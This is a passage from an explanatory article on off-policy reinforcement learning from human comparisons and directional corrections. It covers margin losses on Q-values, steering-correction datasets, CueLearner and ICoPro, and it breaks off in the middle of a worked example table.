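# Learning from pairwise human judgements of actions in off-policy reinforcement learning

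## Comparing actions and learning from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward over time. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that determines the reward. A person who can neither write that rule nor do the task may still be able to judge which of two actions is better in a given situation. Such a judgement is a *comparison*, and the person who supplies it, or a program standing in for a person, is the *labeller*. Researchers train agents on comparisons, alone or together with a reward. They often add recordings of another driver, robot or program at work, because recordings are less expensive than letting a half-trained machine act for itself.

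### A car, a bend and a critic

Suppose a car has to choose a steering angle ten times a second. The *state* s is the information it has at one moment: the camera image, its speed and its position in the lane. The *action* a is the steering angle, anywhere from 30 degrees right to 30 degrees left. A *policy* π is a rule that maps each state to either one angle or a probability distribution over angles. The car earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays in its lane and 0 otherwise.

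The reward for one step says little about whether an angle was wise, since a car can be in its lane now and in a ditch two seconds later. The *Q-value* takes in the later steps. It is the total discounted reward that the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, and a car that never leaves its lane collects a discounted total of 10. The difference in Q-value between two actions in the same state is the *action gap*. It can be tiny. For example, steering half a degree too far at the start of a bend barely reduces the total reward if the policy corrects it a tenth of a second later.

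The true Q-values are unknown, so a neural network called the *critic* estimates them. In many systems, the policy is a second network, the *actor*, which is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimated Q-values. Both networks learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that each contain a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state s′. The buffer may contain *off-policy data*, which are steps recorded under a policy other than the one being trained, such as a human driver or an earlier version of the car's policy.

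The critic learns from these steps by the *temporal-difference loss*, which Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, write (up to a factor of one half) as the average over the buffer of

[Q(s, a) − (r + γQ̄(s′, a′))]², with a′ chosen by the policy π

where Q̄ is a copy of the critic that lags behind it to keep training stable. Say the recording shows the car steering 6 degrees left into a gentle left-hand bend. The critic values that at 5, the reward is 1, and the critic puts the policy's choice in the next state at 6. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, the squared error is 1.96, and training moves the estimate up from 5. The critic is correcting one of its guesses with another guess one step further on.

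### Actions missing from the recording

The problem is that the policy in training chooses a′, and it may well choose an action that the recorded driver never took. Suppose every recorded angle in this bend lies between 2 and 8 degrees left. The critic still outputs a value for 25 degrees left, but no recorded data constrains that value.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even when the critic's errors average zero. If three angles are each truly worth 6 and the critic puts them at 4, 6 and 8, its errors average zero, but the highest estimate is 8. Suppose the actor picks 25 degrees left in the next state because the critic wrongly values it at 20, twice what perfect driving could earn. The target for the recorded 6 degrees becomes 19 instead of 6.4. This error of 12.6 then passes back through the recording, shrinking to nine tenths of its size at each step.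 An agent that could drive would try 25 degrees, leave the road and lower the estimate, but *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that an agent confined to a fixed recording cannot correct its estimates this way.

In their experiments, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot and the other only learned from the record. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When it learned from a million steps recorded from an expert instead, it soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The actions that the critic misjudges are also fairly predictable. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions had on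 average 60 to 80 percent of the largest possible magnitude, while the action with the highest estimated value almost always sat at the edge of the allowed range, which for the car means turning the steering wheel as far as it will go.

One remedy, used by Fujimoto and colleagues, is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Another is to lower the estimated value of all unrecorded actions. Both tie the agent to the recorded driver, whether that driver was good or bad. A comparison can be more specific, because a person can judge that steering 25 degrees is worse than steering 6 degrees in a gentle bend without any car having to try it.

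### Why compare rather than score

The person could also give each action a mark. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Paul Christiano imagines doing this and reports that it "feels really hard". His rating of an action would depend on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and he often has no sense of how good an option is in isolation. Marks also have to be sensitive enough to separate 5 degrees from 6 and consistent enough to mean the same thing an hour later, and these requirements conflict.

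That claim comes from introspection, but it also has experimental support. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave numbers and others compared pairs. The researchers converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors in the same way for both groups. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17 percent with comparisons and 46 percent with numbers. For advertising taglines, the rates were 29 and 31 percent, though "error" here means disagreement, since no right answer exists. Comparing was also faster in every task.

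A comparison carries only one bit of information, however, while a mark out of 100 carries more. Shah and colleagues found that, under a standard model of noisy judgement, the error in the final estimate shrinks at the same rate for both methods as the number of answers grows. Comparisons therefore give a more accurate estimate only when the noise in each answer is low enough. They suggest testing a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

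None of those tasks involved watching an agent act. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored game-playing agents in real time, and they gave very different scores at different moments to stretches of play that looked nearly identical. Some of that scatter may come from scoring live, since a score can land a little after the behaviour that prompted it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their experiments measured how well agents learned from each kind of feedback. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores, but a program supplied both, so the advantage came from an easier fitting problem and not from human consistency. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

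Comparing options can also be tiring. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair of robot configurations required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 in half an hour and were very tired by then. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, and a steering angle can take any value in a continuous range. Any practical system therefore has to use each comparison to infer preferences between angles that nobody compared.

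### The labeller has to see ahead

Most work on learning from human preferences compares *trajectories*, stretches of behaviour that the labeller watches from start to finish, rather than single actions. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes the tradeoff. Trajectories are easier for a person to judge because she sees how things turned out, but the algorithm must then work out which of the many actions deserve the credit. Comparing single actions makes the algorithm's job simple, since picking the preferred action in every state already gives the best long-term result, but the person has to know what each action leads to.

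Whether a labeller should prefer steering 3 or 6 degrees left at the start of a bend depends on how the road continues and who steers next. Three degrees is fine if the policy soon steers further left, but bad if it holds the wheel still. The Q-value is defined for a particular policy π, whereas the labeller has to assume one, usually without saying so. Wirth and colleagues describe one solution, from Fürnkranz and colleagues in 2012, which is to run a given policy forward from each action and let the labeller compare the results.

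If a labeller has false beliefs about where an action will lead, a learner can infer the wrong reward from their choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with a robot on a grid and a treasure to its right. A person prefers a step left because they believe that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right. The grid does not wrap. A learner that knows this, and assumes that the person knows it too, can explain the choice only by a large reward on the left.

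Hindsight also changes judgements considerably, at least for machine judges. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI model ranked the actions in a sequence, first without seeing what followed and then seeing more and more of it. Showing the immediate result moved each action by 1.95 places on average, and showing the whole sequence moved it by 3.30. For example, opening a microwave scored higher once the judge could see a mug being heated in it. People may not shift as much, but a labeller shown a single action always has to judge it without seeing what followed.

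Even short clips are more useful than single frames. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and report that single frames would have needed far more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. Comparing two actions is therefore the hardest judgement for people to make, but it directly addresses the decision that the car has to make.

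### From a comparison to a loss

Write a⁺ for the preferred action and a⁻ for the other. A critic that agrees with the labeller has Q(s, a⁺) above Q(s, a⁻). The *hinge loss* asks for a lead of at least m, the margin:

max(0, m − [Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻)])

It is a *margin loss*: zero once the critic meets the requirement, and growing with the shortfall. Wirth and colleagues list several earlier preference methods that use it with m = 1. The *logistic loss* has no threshold:

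ln(1 + exp(−[Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, a⁻)]))

The loss comes from a model of how the labeller chooses between actions. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the probability of a person picking one action over another in the same state rises smoothly with the first action's reward minus the second's. If Q-values replace rewards, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the person's actual answer.

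Suppose the critic values 6 degrees left at 7.0, and the labeller prefers it to each of three other angles. With m = 1:

| Rejected angle | Its Q-value | Lead of 6 degrees | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree left | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 degrees left | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 12 degrees left | 7.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 |

The critic satisfies the comparison with 1 degree and violates the one with 12. It orders the comparison with 4 degrees correctly, but the lead is smaller than the 1 that the hinge loss requires. The hinge loss pushes at full strength until the lead reaches 1 and then stops, leaving the temporal-difference loss to determine any further change. The logistic loss pushes at 0.62 of that strength on the 12-degree pair and 0.18 on the 1-degree pair, and its push never falls to zero.

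The margin is in units of Q-value. If the true action gap between 4 and 6 degrees is 0.05, a margin of 1 forces the critic to exaggerate it twentyfold, while the temporal-difference loss pulls the other way. If a labeller prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the three differences in Q-value must add up to zero, so the hinge losses add up to at least three times the margin for any critic. Simple mistakes are easier to allow for than such contradictions. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the logistic loss from any one label at about 3. Without that assumption, the loss from a single mistake has no upper limit.

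The margin can apply to the policy's log-probabilities instead of Q-values, with ln π(a⁺|s) − ln π(a⁻|s) in the square brackets. With m = 1, the policy must then make the preferred action about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and no critic is needed. If the policy outputs a single angle, the margin can instead apply to distance, so that the output must be closer to a⁺ than to a⁻ by at least m. For example, if 6 degrees is preferred to 1 and the margin is 2 degrees, a policy that outputs 4 has a loss of 1, and the loss reaches zero at 4.5. *Behaviour cloning*, supervised learning that copies recorded actions as exact targets, would keep moving the output until it reached 6.

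### Three smoothness assumptions

A margin on distance takes for granted that distance between actions has something to do with value, and so does any method that stretches one comparison over many angles. At least three different assumptions go under the name of smoothness:

- *Bounded rate*: the Q-value changes by at most some constant L for each degree of steering.
- *Nearer is better*: of two angles, the one closer to the best angle is worth at least as much.
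- *Preferred side*: if one draws a boundary between two compared angles, the best angle lies on the same side as the preferred one.

The bounded-rate assumption limits how fast the value changes but not in which direction, so it cannot rank two angles by itself, whereas the nearer-is-better and preferred-side assumptions can. If the boundary is halfway between the compared angles, making the preferred-side assumption for every possible pair is equivalent to assuming that nearer is better. A method that relies on the preferred-side assumption needs it to hold only for the pairs that somebody compared, which is a much weaker requirement. The preferred-side assumption also suits a labeller who can say "more to the left" without knowing how much more. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) treats such relative corrections as giving a direction but no distance.

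Both conditions fail when a parked car is in the lane. Steering 10 degrees left passes it comfortably, steering 10 degrees right just squeezes by, and going straight hits it. Going straight is closer to the best angle than steering 10 degrees right, but its outcome is much worse. A labeller comparing those two actions correctly prefers 10 degrees right, which puts the best angle on the wrong side of the boundary. Bounded rate can still hold if L is large enough. Choi and Xu rank actions by their closeness to a successful one, but they call that ordering a heuristic and accept that it may fail for individual actions.

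## Backseat Driver: one person drives and another corrects

A passenger can often tell that a car should turn further left without knowing the correct angle. *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Littman and Papakipos, 2019) used this ability to train a policy that steers using images from one front-facing camera. People did all the driving and labelling before training began, so no half-trained policy controlled the car during data collection.

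Recordings of good driving rarely show a car that has drifted to the side of the road, so a policy that copies them does not learn how to get back. A person therefore also drove badly on purpose in a simulator. The hour of data consisted of 20 minutes of good driving, 20 minutes of weaving, and 20 minutes of moving to one side of the road, driving straight for a while and returning to the middle.

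### Turning corrections into scores

The labeller turned a steering wheel left if the car should steer further left, and right if it should steer further right. The size of the turn only had to show roughly how large the error was. The researchers had first considered a slider from −1 to 1, but the right score would change suddenly whenever a car heading off the road began to turn back. Asking for the correct steering angle was no better, because people find it hard to judge when their own steering has no effect on the car.

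A formula then converted each correction c, divided by the largest correction in the data, into a score w:

w = 1 − |c| if c points the same way as the car's steering, or is at most 5 degrees

w = −|c| otherwise

Suppose the car is steering left. If the labeller turns the wheel left by 0.3 of the maximum, the score is 0.7. If the labeller turns it right by the same amount, the score is −0.3. All the good driving got a score of 1.

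The formula is meant to score turning too little in the correct direction above turning the wrong way. But it also gives a negative score to a car that turns in the correct direction and goes more than 5 degrees too far. This formula also has a jump at 5 degrees. If the largest correction is 50 degrees, a correction against the steering gives a score of 0.9 when it is just under 5 degrees and −0.1 when it is just over. More importantly, the score no longer shows which way the labeller wanted the car to go.

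### Learning from bad examples

For a recorded angle a with score w, the loss is

w[a − π(s)]²

where π(s) is the angle that the policy outputs. If every score is 1, this is behaviour cloning. A smaller positive score pulls the policy towards the recorded angle less strongly, and a negative score pushes it away.

That push gets stronger with distance. Suppose that in one state 6 degrees left has a score of 1 and 10 degrees left has a score of −0.5. The sum of the two losses is lowest at 2 degrees rather than 6, because the push away from 10 moves the policy past 6 until the pull back toward 6 balances it. If the negative scores outweigh the positive ones, the sum has no such minimum and the policy turns the wheel as far as it will go.

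The push can also go in the wrong direction. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the recorded action is −1 with a score of −1, the best action is 1, and the policy currently outputs −2. The loss pushes the policy further below −2, away from the best action. An agent learning by trial and error would sample actions on both sides of its current choice and gradually find the better ones. A fixed recording contains the same bad action on every pass, so the loss pushes the policy away from that action each time.

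They also tried a loss that raises the distance to the power 2w, so that the push from a bad example fades with distance. Training converged only after they cut the weight of bad examples to a tenth. In another attempt, they trained a network, FNet, to predict the score of any angle in any state, so that the car could choose the angle with the highest predicted score. FNet resembles a critic, except that it learned directly from the labeller's scores, without a temporal-difference loss. Its predictions seemed to depend mainly on the state rather than the angle, because most actions recorded in bad states had bad scores. Such a network can't be used to find the angle that would get the car out of a bad state.

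The simple score-weighted loss worked best. In the simulator, the researchers measured how long each policy drove before it crashed or had all four tyres off the road. With the default settings, the car lasted about 6 seconds, and rounding every score to −1 or 1 raised this to about 30. Raising the learning rate instead helped even more, so the small scores had probably only been slowing training.

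The policy trained on good and bad examples lasted over 1.5 times as long as one trained by behaviour cloning, averaged over three training runs with eight drives per run. Each method used its best learning rate. Three runs are few, but the cloned policy copied only actions with positive scores, so the gain suggests that bad driving contains useful information. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of adding each correction to the recorded angle and copying the sum.

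The scores, like comparisons, depend on who drives next. Beck and colleagues consider this a minor problem in their data, because steering back to the middle of the road is good for almost any driver.

### A correction as a comparison

Beck's thesis, *Human-Actor Human-Critic* (2020), keeps the direction of each correction. The "critic" in the title is the human labeller, not a network. Each record contains a state s, the driver's action a and a correction f, so a + f is the action the labeller had in mind. If the driver steers 1 degree left and the correction is 4 degrees left, the labeller is suggesting 5 degrees left.

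A correction therefore implies that a + f is better than a. The labeller chose a + f, so the correction also indicates roughly where the best action is. But nobody carried out a + f, and the labeller may have misjudged it.

Beck assumes that the labeller's errors grow with the driver's. If a* is the best action, then

a + f = a* + bias + noise

where the bias has size c_b × |a − a*| and the noise has variance c_v × |a − a*|. With c_b = 0.4, the suggestion is 0.8 degrees off when the driver is 2 degrees off, and 7.6 degrees off when the driver is 19 degrees off. This model lets the driver choose actions in any way at all. It also needs no reward and no division of the drive into episodes.

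Under this model, however, a + f is not always better than a. Bias alone does no harm at c_b = 0.4, because the suggestion is always closer to the best action than the driver's action was. Noise is worse, because its standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the driver's distance from the best action. With actions between −1 and 1, c_v = 0.4 and no bias, the suggestion is closer to the best action about 89 percent of the time when the driver is off by 1. When the driver is off by 0.1, it is closer only 38 percent of the time, so most corrections to an error that small make the action worse.

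*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty without a noise model. If value falls off equally on both sides of 6 degrees, a driver at 2 degrees benefits from any leftward correction of less than 8 degrees, while a driver at 5.5 degrees benefits only from one of less than 1 degree. In both cases, a correction that gives only a direction just has to point left.

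They compared the two kinds of correction on a simulated pendulum, with a program giving the corrections. The methods that used the size of each correction became unstable near the desired motion when the corrections were slightly too large, while their direction-only method kept improving. In a user study with two simulated robot games, people succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections with the direction-only method. These methods learn the weights of a cost function for a whole motion, so the results are more relevant to how people correct than to Beck's losses.

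The size of a correction seems to add little in a more recent system too. In *ORPA*, Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust the actions of a fixed robot policy after feedback such as "too left" or "too high". A program made the training labels by displacing objects. When two simulated arms passed a cube between them under conditions that caused failures, the original policy succeeded 60 percent of the time. The adjusted policy reached 92.3 percent with direction alone and 91.7 percent with direction and size. On a harder insertion task, adding size helped a little, raising success from 80.3 to 84.7 percent. The network could use its view of the scene to infer how far to move, which may be why adding size made little difference.

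Beck offers no measurements of real labellers to support the claim that their errors grow with distance. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. In that study, 60 people corrected a robot arm by hand as it put shapes into holes. They omitted 11 percent of the necessary corrections when the robot usually failed, but 3 percent when it usually succeeded. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the robot that usually succeeded, 10 percent compared with 2 percent. So whether a person corrects a given mistake can depend on what they have come to expect from the robot.

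This matters for both of Beck's systems because they treat a missing correction as approval. A correction of zero gives a perfect score of 1 in the 2019 formula, and in the thesis it means the driver's action was exactly right.

### Five losses

Beck compares five losses. Four have a directed version, which uses f itself, and an undirected version, which uses only its size, |f|. The undirected version suits a labeller who can say how wrong an action was but not in which direction.

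- *Cloning* minimises the squared distance between the policy's output and a + f, or a if the direction is unknown.
- *Filtered cloning* does the same but discards every record whose correction exceeds a limit.
- *Variance weighting* divides the squared distance by |f|, since a large correction is supposed to be noisier.
- *FNet* predicts |f| for each of 100 possible actions, and the car takes the action with the smallest prediction. It has only an undirected version.
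- The *margin loss* is zero if the policy's output is within a certain tolerance, which grows with |f|, and increases quadratically outside it.

Suppose the driver chose 0.6, the correction was −0.4 and the policy now outputs 0.3. With a filter limit of 0.2 and a margin uncertainty of 0.2, the losses as Beck codes them are:

| Loss | Direction known | Only size known |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.010 | 0.090 |
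| Filtered cloning | 0 | 0 |
| Variance weighting | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.012 |

If the direction of the correction is known, cloning and variance weighting pull the policy towards 0.2, as the labeller wanted. If only its size is known, they pull the policy towards 0.6, the action the labeller objected to. The undirected margin loss pushes it the other way, towards 0.28.

Variance weighting can also let a record with a tiny correction outweigh many others, and it gives an uncorrected action, where |f| = 0, infinite weight. A correction may be tiny only because the labeller made an error. Suppose the best action is 0.5, the driver chose −0.5 and a noisy labeller suggested −0.4. The correction is only 0.1, so this bad suggestion gets ten times the weight of an accurate suggestion of 0.5, which would be a correction of 1.

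### How the margin works

With an uncertainty of 0.2, the undirected margin loss allows a 20 percent error in the size of the correction, |f|, so the policy's output must be between 0.8|f| and 1.2|f| away from the driver's action. If the driver chose 0.6 and |f| is 0.4, the distance must be between 0.32 and 0.48. This allows outputs from 0.12 to 0.28 and from 0.92 to 1, the end of the range.

It takes a second such judgement to tell the two sides apart. Suppose that in the same state a driver chose −0.2 and |f| was again 0.4. This allows 0.12 to 0.28 or −0.68 to −0.52. Only 0.12 to 0.28 satisfies both requirements, so the direction can be inferred from the two distances, even though the labeller never gave it.

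Training can also reach that interval. A policy at 0.95 satisfies the requirement from the first record, but the second pulls it down. Between 0.92 and 0.28, the first record pushes the policy away from 0.6 while the second pulls it towards −0.2, and together they always push it down. But in a real recording the same state rarely occurs twice, so the network has to combine judgements from similar states. This works only if the best action changes little between them.

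With directed corrections, the description and the code disagree. According to the text, the loss is zero within a ball around a + f whose radius is the uncertainty times |f|. The pseudo-code is

max([a + f − π(s)]² − u|f|, 0)

where u is the uncertainty. It compares a squared distance with a tolerance that is linear in |f|, so the actual radius is the square root of u|f|. For a = 0.6, f = −0.4 and u = 0.2, the text allows outputs from 0.12 to 0.28, while the code allows −0.08 to 0.48.

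This difference changes what a small correction means. If the driver chose 0.3 and the labeller suggested 0.2, the code allows anything from about 0.06 to 0.34, including the driver's own choice. The same happens with any correction smaller than u, so these corrections no longer express a preference for a + f over a. That may be sensible for a noisy labeller, because small corrections are the most likely to be wrong, and the square root matches the way the standard deviation grows in Beck's noise model. The radius in the text suits a biased labeller better, because the bias grows in proportion to the distance.

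In both versions, the loss specifies a region rather than a single target. *From Action Labels to Sets* develops this idea by interpreting each correction as a set of acceptable actions.

### Testing the losses on a cosine curve

Beck tested the losses on a problem with a known answer. The state was a number between −5 and 5, and the best action was its cosine. A program chose random actions between −1 and 1 and corrected them, simulating a perfect labeller, a variable one (c_v = 0.4) and a biased one (c_b = 0.4). Each network learned from 50, 100 or 150 points. After searching for the best settings, Beck trained every model with five random seeds and measured the squared distance between the learned curve and the cosine.

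The margin losses did best in both the directed and undirected versions. Filtered cloning did surprisingly well for a method that throws away much of its data. FNet was about as good as the other undirected methods that use the feedback, but worse than every directed method. Undirected cloning learned a curve unrelated to what the labeller wanted, as expected, since it copies random actions.

Variance weighting did worse than plain cloning with a variable labeller and known directions, the case it was designed for. Beck suggests that |f| may be a reasonable estimate of the driver's error only when the labeller is not very noisy, which would defeat the purpose of the weighting. Variance weighting did comparatively well with the biased labeller, perhaps because it gives less weight to the most biased suggestions.

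In another test, the program doubled the size of the corrections it reported, and the networks had to learn the scale. The results were similar. This is encouraging for the use of steering wheels, since people who consistently exaggerate their corrections would do little harm.

The experiment favours the margin loss, though. The simulated labellers follow the noise model that motivated the loss, and the score is a distance from the cosine, so closer actions are better by definition. Actions also have no effect on the next state, so small errors cannot build up as they can in driving.

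Beck intended driving to be the real test, using 60 minutes of simulated driving in which the driver deliberately wandered across the road. A person gave steering corrections while the recording played back in real time. The results were inconclusive, mainly because the best steering angle in each frame was unknown. Beck tried using frames with very small corrections as ground truth, but most of these came from good driving, so they were a poor test of recovering from mistakes. Variance weighting did best on those frames but worse when all frames were counted. FNet did far worse than everything else on both measures, so the feedback may have been too noisy or the data too scarce. Having the policies drive in the simulator, as the 2019 policies did, would have been a better test, and Beck proposes it for future work.

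### Does value follow distance?

The thesis assumes that the Q-value of the best policy falls steadily as the required correction grows. Beck doubts that this nearer-is-better assumption always holds, since an action with a high Q-value can be right next to one with a low Q-value.

Beck replies that a common kind of reinforcement learning already makes a similar assumption. Many policies choose actions from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on one preferred action. Suppose the centre is at 0 degrees, 10 degrees left turns out badly, and 15 degrees left would be excellent. Training then moves the whole curve to the right, which also makes 15 degrees left less likely. Beck adds that if the data includes the good region, the margin loss can remove most of the bad action's influence.

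This shows that the assumption is common, but it could still be harmful. An agent with a Gaussian policy keeps sampling actions, so it may still try 15 degrees and move back, but an agent that learns only from a fixed recording can't. Choi and Xu later tested ordering actions by distance in RankQ.

### CueLearner: directions that guide exploration

A directional correction can also help an agent that has a reward and can act for itself. Earlier methods used each correction to change the policy directly. In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), for example, the labeller gives −1, 0 or 1 for each dimension of the action, and the program multiplies this by a fixed step size. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict the labeller's direction for any state and action, so it can guide the agent in states that nobody labelled.

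The direction is defined as the one in which the Q-value rises fastest, or zero if the action is already the best. The network learns to output a step of fixed size in that direction, such as 20 degrees for a walking robot, so the labeller doesn't have to say how far to go. To improve an action, the program adds the predicted step, runs the network on the new action, and repeats this until the steps become very small or it reaches a limit.

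Following local directions does not require actions closer to the best one to be better, but it may not lead to the best one. When a car is already passing a parked vehicle on the right, steering further right may be a small improvement even if passing on the left would be much better. Repeated steps can also move the action away from those the labeller judged, where the network's predictions become unreliable. The researchers reduce this problem by collecting new labels on the improved actions and, for some tasks, limiting the total change to the action.

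During reinforcement learning, the robot follows the improved actions in every second episode and its own policy in the others, until the guidance ends after a set number of episodes. All of these steps go into the replay buffer with the rewards the robot received, so the learning algorithm must be off-policy. The critic's loss doesn't use the labels, whereas a margin loss on Q-values would. A wrong direction can waste an episode, but the reward still determines what the critic learns from it.

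Programs supplied the labels in all the simulated experiments, which the researchers repeated with five random seeds. In a billiards game, the reward was 1 for pocketing a ball and 0 otherwise. With 500 to 1,000 directional labels, the agent needed about a third fewer training steps than without guidance. Labels that only marked an action as good or bad gave the same speedup, but the agent needed five times as many. An equal number of demonstrations of the best shot did no better than directional labels.

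The other task was to walk a simulated four-legged robot to a goal without hitting anything. Rewards came only at the goal or on a collision, and ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress. Guidance worked with 350 to 500 directional labels, while good-or-bad labels required almost ten times as many. Here 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough, probably because walking straight towards the goal is a good strategy. A simple rule that made the robot walk straight towards the goal helped about as much.

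The researchers then labelled 500 actions themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The labelling took under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds per label, and produced enough data to train a policy in simulation. On a real robot, the policy crossed several obstacle courses with few collisions and some minor scrapes. They report no success rate for these runs, so the figures for how many labels a task needs still come from experiments in which programs gave the labels.

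The same method can adjust a finished policy. When a rotated sensor reduced the simulated robot's success rate from 93 to 72 percent, 500 labels brought it back up to 82. In another test, labels that favoured one side taught the robot to pass obstacles on that side in 96 percent of cases, without reducing its success rate. It did not work in a very different building with doorways and narrow corridors:

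| Steering in the new building | Largest change allowed | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | none | 68% | 4% |
| Learned directions | 60 degrees | 65% | 8% |
| Learned directions | 180 degrees | 61% | 21% |
| Route-planning program | 60 degrees | 73% | 3% |
| Route-planning program | 180 degrees | 93% | 3% |

The planner's results show that the robot could have done much better, but only by making large changes of direction. When the learned directions were allowed to differ that much from the robot's original course, they caused more collisions. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method is good for local adjustments but unsuitable when the robot needs an entirely different route.

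## ICoPro: a margin on Q-values with few labels and a flawed reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present ICoPro, which, unlike CueLearner, uses the labels in the critic's loss. ICoPro trains the critic to value the labeller's action above every other action by a margin, and also fits it to a reward with a temporal-difference loss. The reward can be flawed, as long as it roughly describes the task. The margin comes from earlier work on demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task.

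### From demonstrations to corrections

Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, required the Q-value of the expert's action to exceed that of the next best action by 1. Because experts make mistakes, they allowed smaller margins but penalized the critic in proportion to the shortfall, which is the hinge loss with m = 1. They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a set speed using five pedal actions. Training on fifteen correct actions from a program together with data from random driving gave better results on average than training on either source alone.

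Their critic estimated Q-values for the current policy, however, and not for the best one. If the current policy drives badly after the expert's action, that action may really be worth less than another. Chemali and Lazaric (2015), in *Direct Policy Iteration with Demonstrations*, point out that the result may then neither estimate the values well nor satisfy the expert's constraints. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, instead estimated the Q-values of the best policy, under which a good expert's action should come first. They used the form of the margin loss that later systems adopted:

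max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and l is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for all others. Only the action that most violates the requirement contributes to the loss. For large sets of actions, *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that averages over all violating actions.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) applied this loss to neural networks in a system called DQfD. The margin loss keeps the values of actions missing from the recording below the value of the human player's action. Without it, the temporal-difference loss would spread overestimates of the missing actions' values to earlier states.

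DQfD first trains on the demonstrations alone. It then acts in the environment and adds its own steps to the replay buffer, but the margin loss still applies only to the demonstrations. A second temporal-difference loss sums ten steps of actual reward before adding a value estimate, which carries values back to earlier states faster.

A human player supplied between 5,574 and 75,472 demonstration steps for each of 42 Atari games. In 41 of them, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than a comparable agent without demonstrations, and in 14 it eventually beat the player's best score. An agent that copied the player without using any reward scored lower than the player in every game. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later combined DQfD with a reward learned from human preferences.

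### Three phases

A correction is easier to give than a demonstration, because the labeller doesn't have to play the whole game. ICoPro repeats three phases:

1. *Data collection.* The agent acts, and the labeller looks at short segments of what it did, 25 steps long in Atari games and 10 in highway driving. The labeller can pick a state and name a better action, or leave the segment alone.
2. *Fine-tuning.* The critic trains on all the corrections so far, using only the margin loss with the labeller's action a_L in place of a_E. This continues until the critic's highest-valued action matches the labeller's in 98 percent of the corrected states.
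3. *Propagation.* The critic trains on the recorded steps with two temporal-difference losses like DQfD's. At the same time, it trains with the margin loss on the corrections and on *pseudo-labels*, which are labels that the system generates itself.

A segment shows what happened after the agent's action, so the labeller can trace a crash back to the lane change that caused it. The labeller still has to imagine what would have followed the corrected action.

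A correction compares only two actions, the labeller's and the agent's. But the margin loss requires the labeller's action to have a higher Q-value than every other action, so in a game with 18 joystick actions it turns one comparison into 17. If the labeller names a decent action that is not the best, the loss can lower the best action's Q-value.

The pseudo-labels cover the states that nobody corrected. In each of these, the system treats the target network's highest-valued action as if the labeller had chosen it. The target network is a lagging copy of the critic. Some other systems train a separate ranking network for this purpose. Propagation starts with a target network copied from the critic right after fine-tuning, so its highest-valued actions in states similar to the corrected ones may already reflect the corrections. Pseudo-labels also keep the critic's highest-valued actions close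 to its earlier ones, which makes training more stable.

The pseudo-labels can also reinforce the critic's mistakes. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) studies another method of widening the action gap and shows that widening the gap can slow learning when the action currently ranked first is not the best one. Jiang and colleagues expect the pseudo-labels to improve during training.

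### How a label reaches earlier states

Suppose a car can steer left, go straight or steer right. The discount factor is 0.99, the margin is 0.05, and the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action. Going straight in an earlier state brings no reward and leads to a later state, where the car goes straight again and the labeller corrects this to "left". The highest value in each row is in bold:

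| State and stage | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
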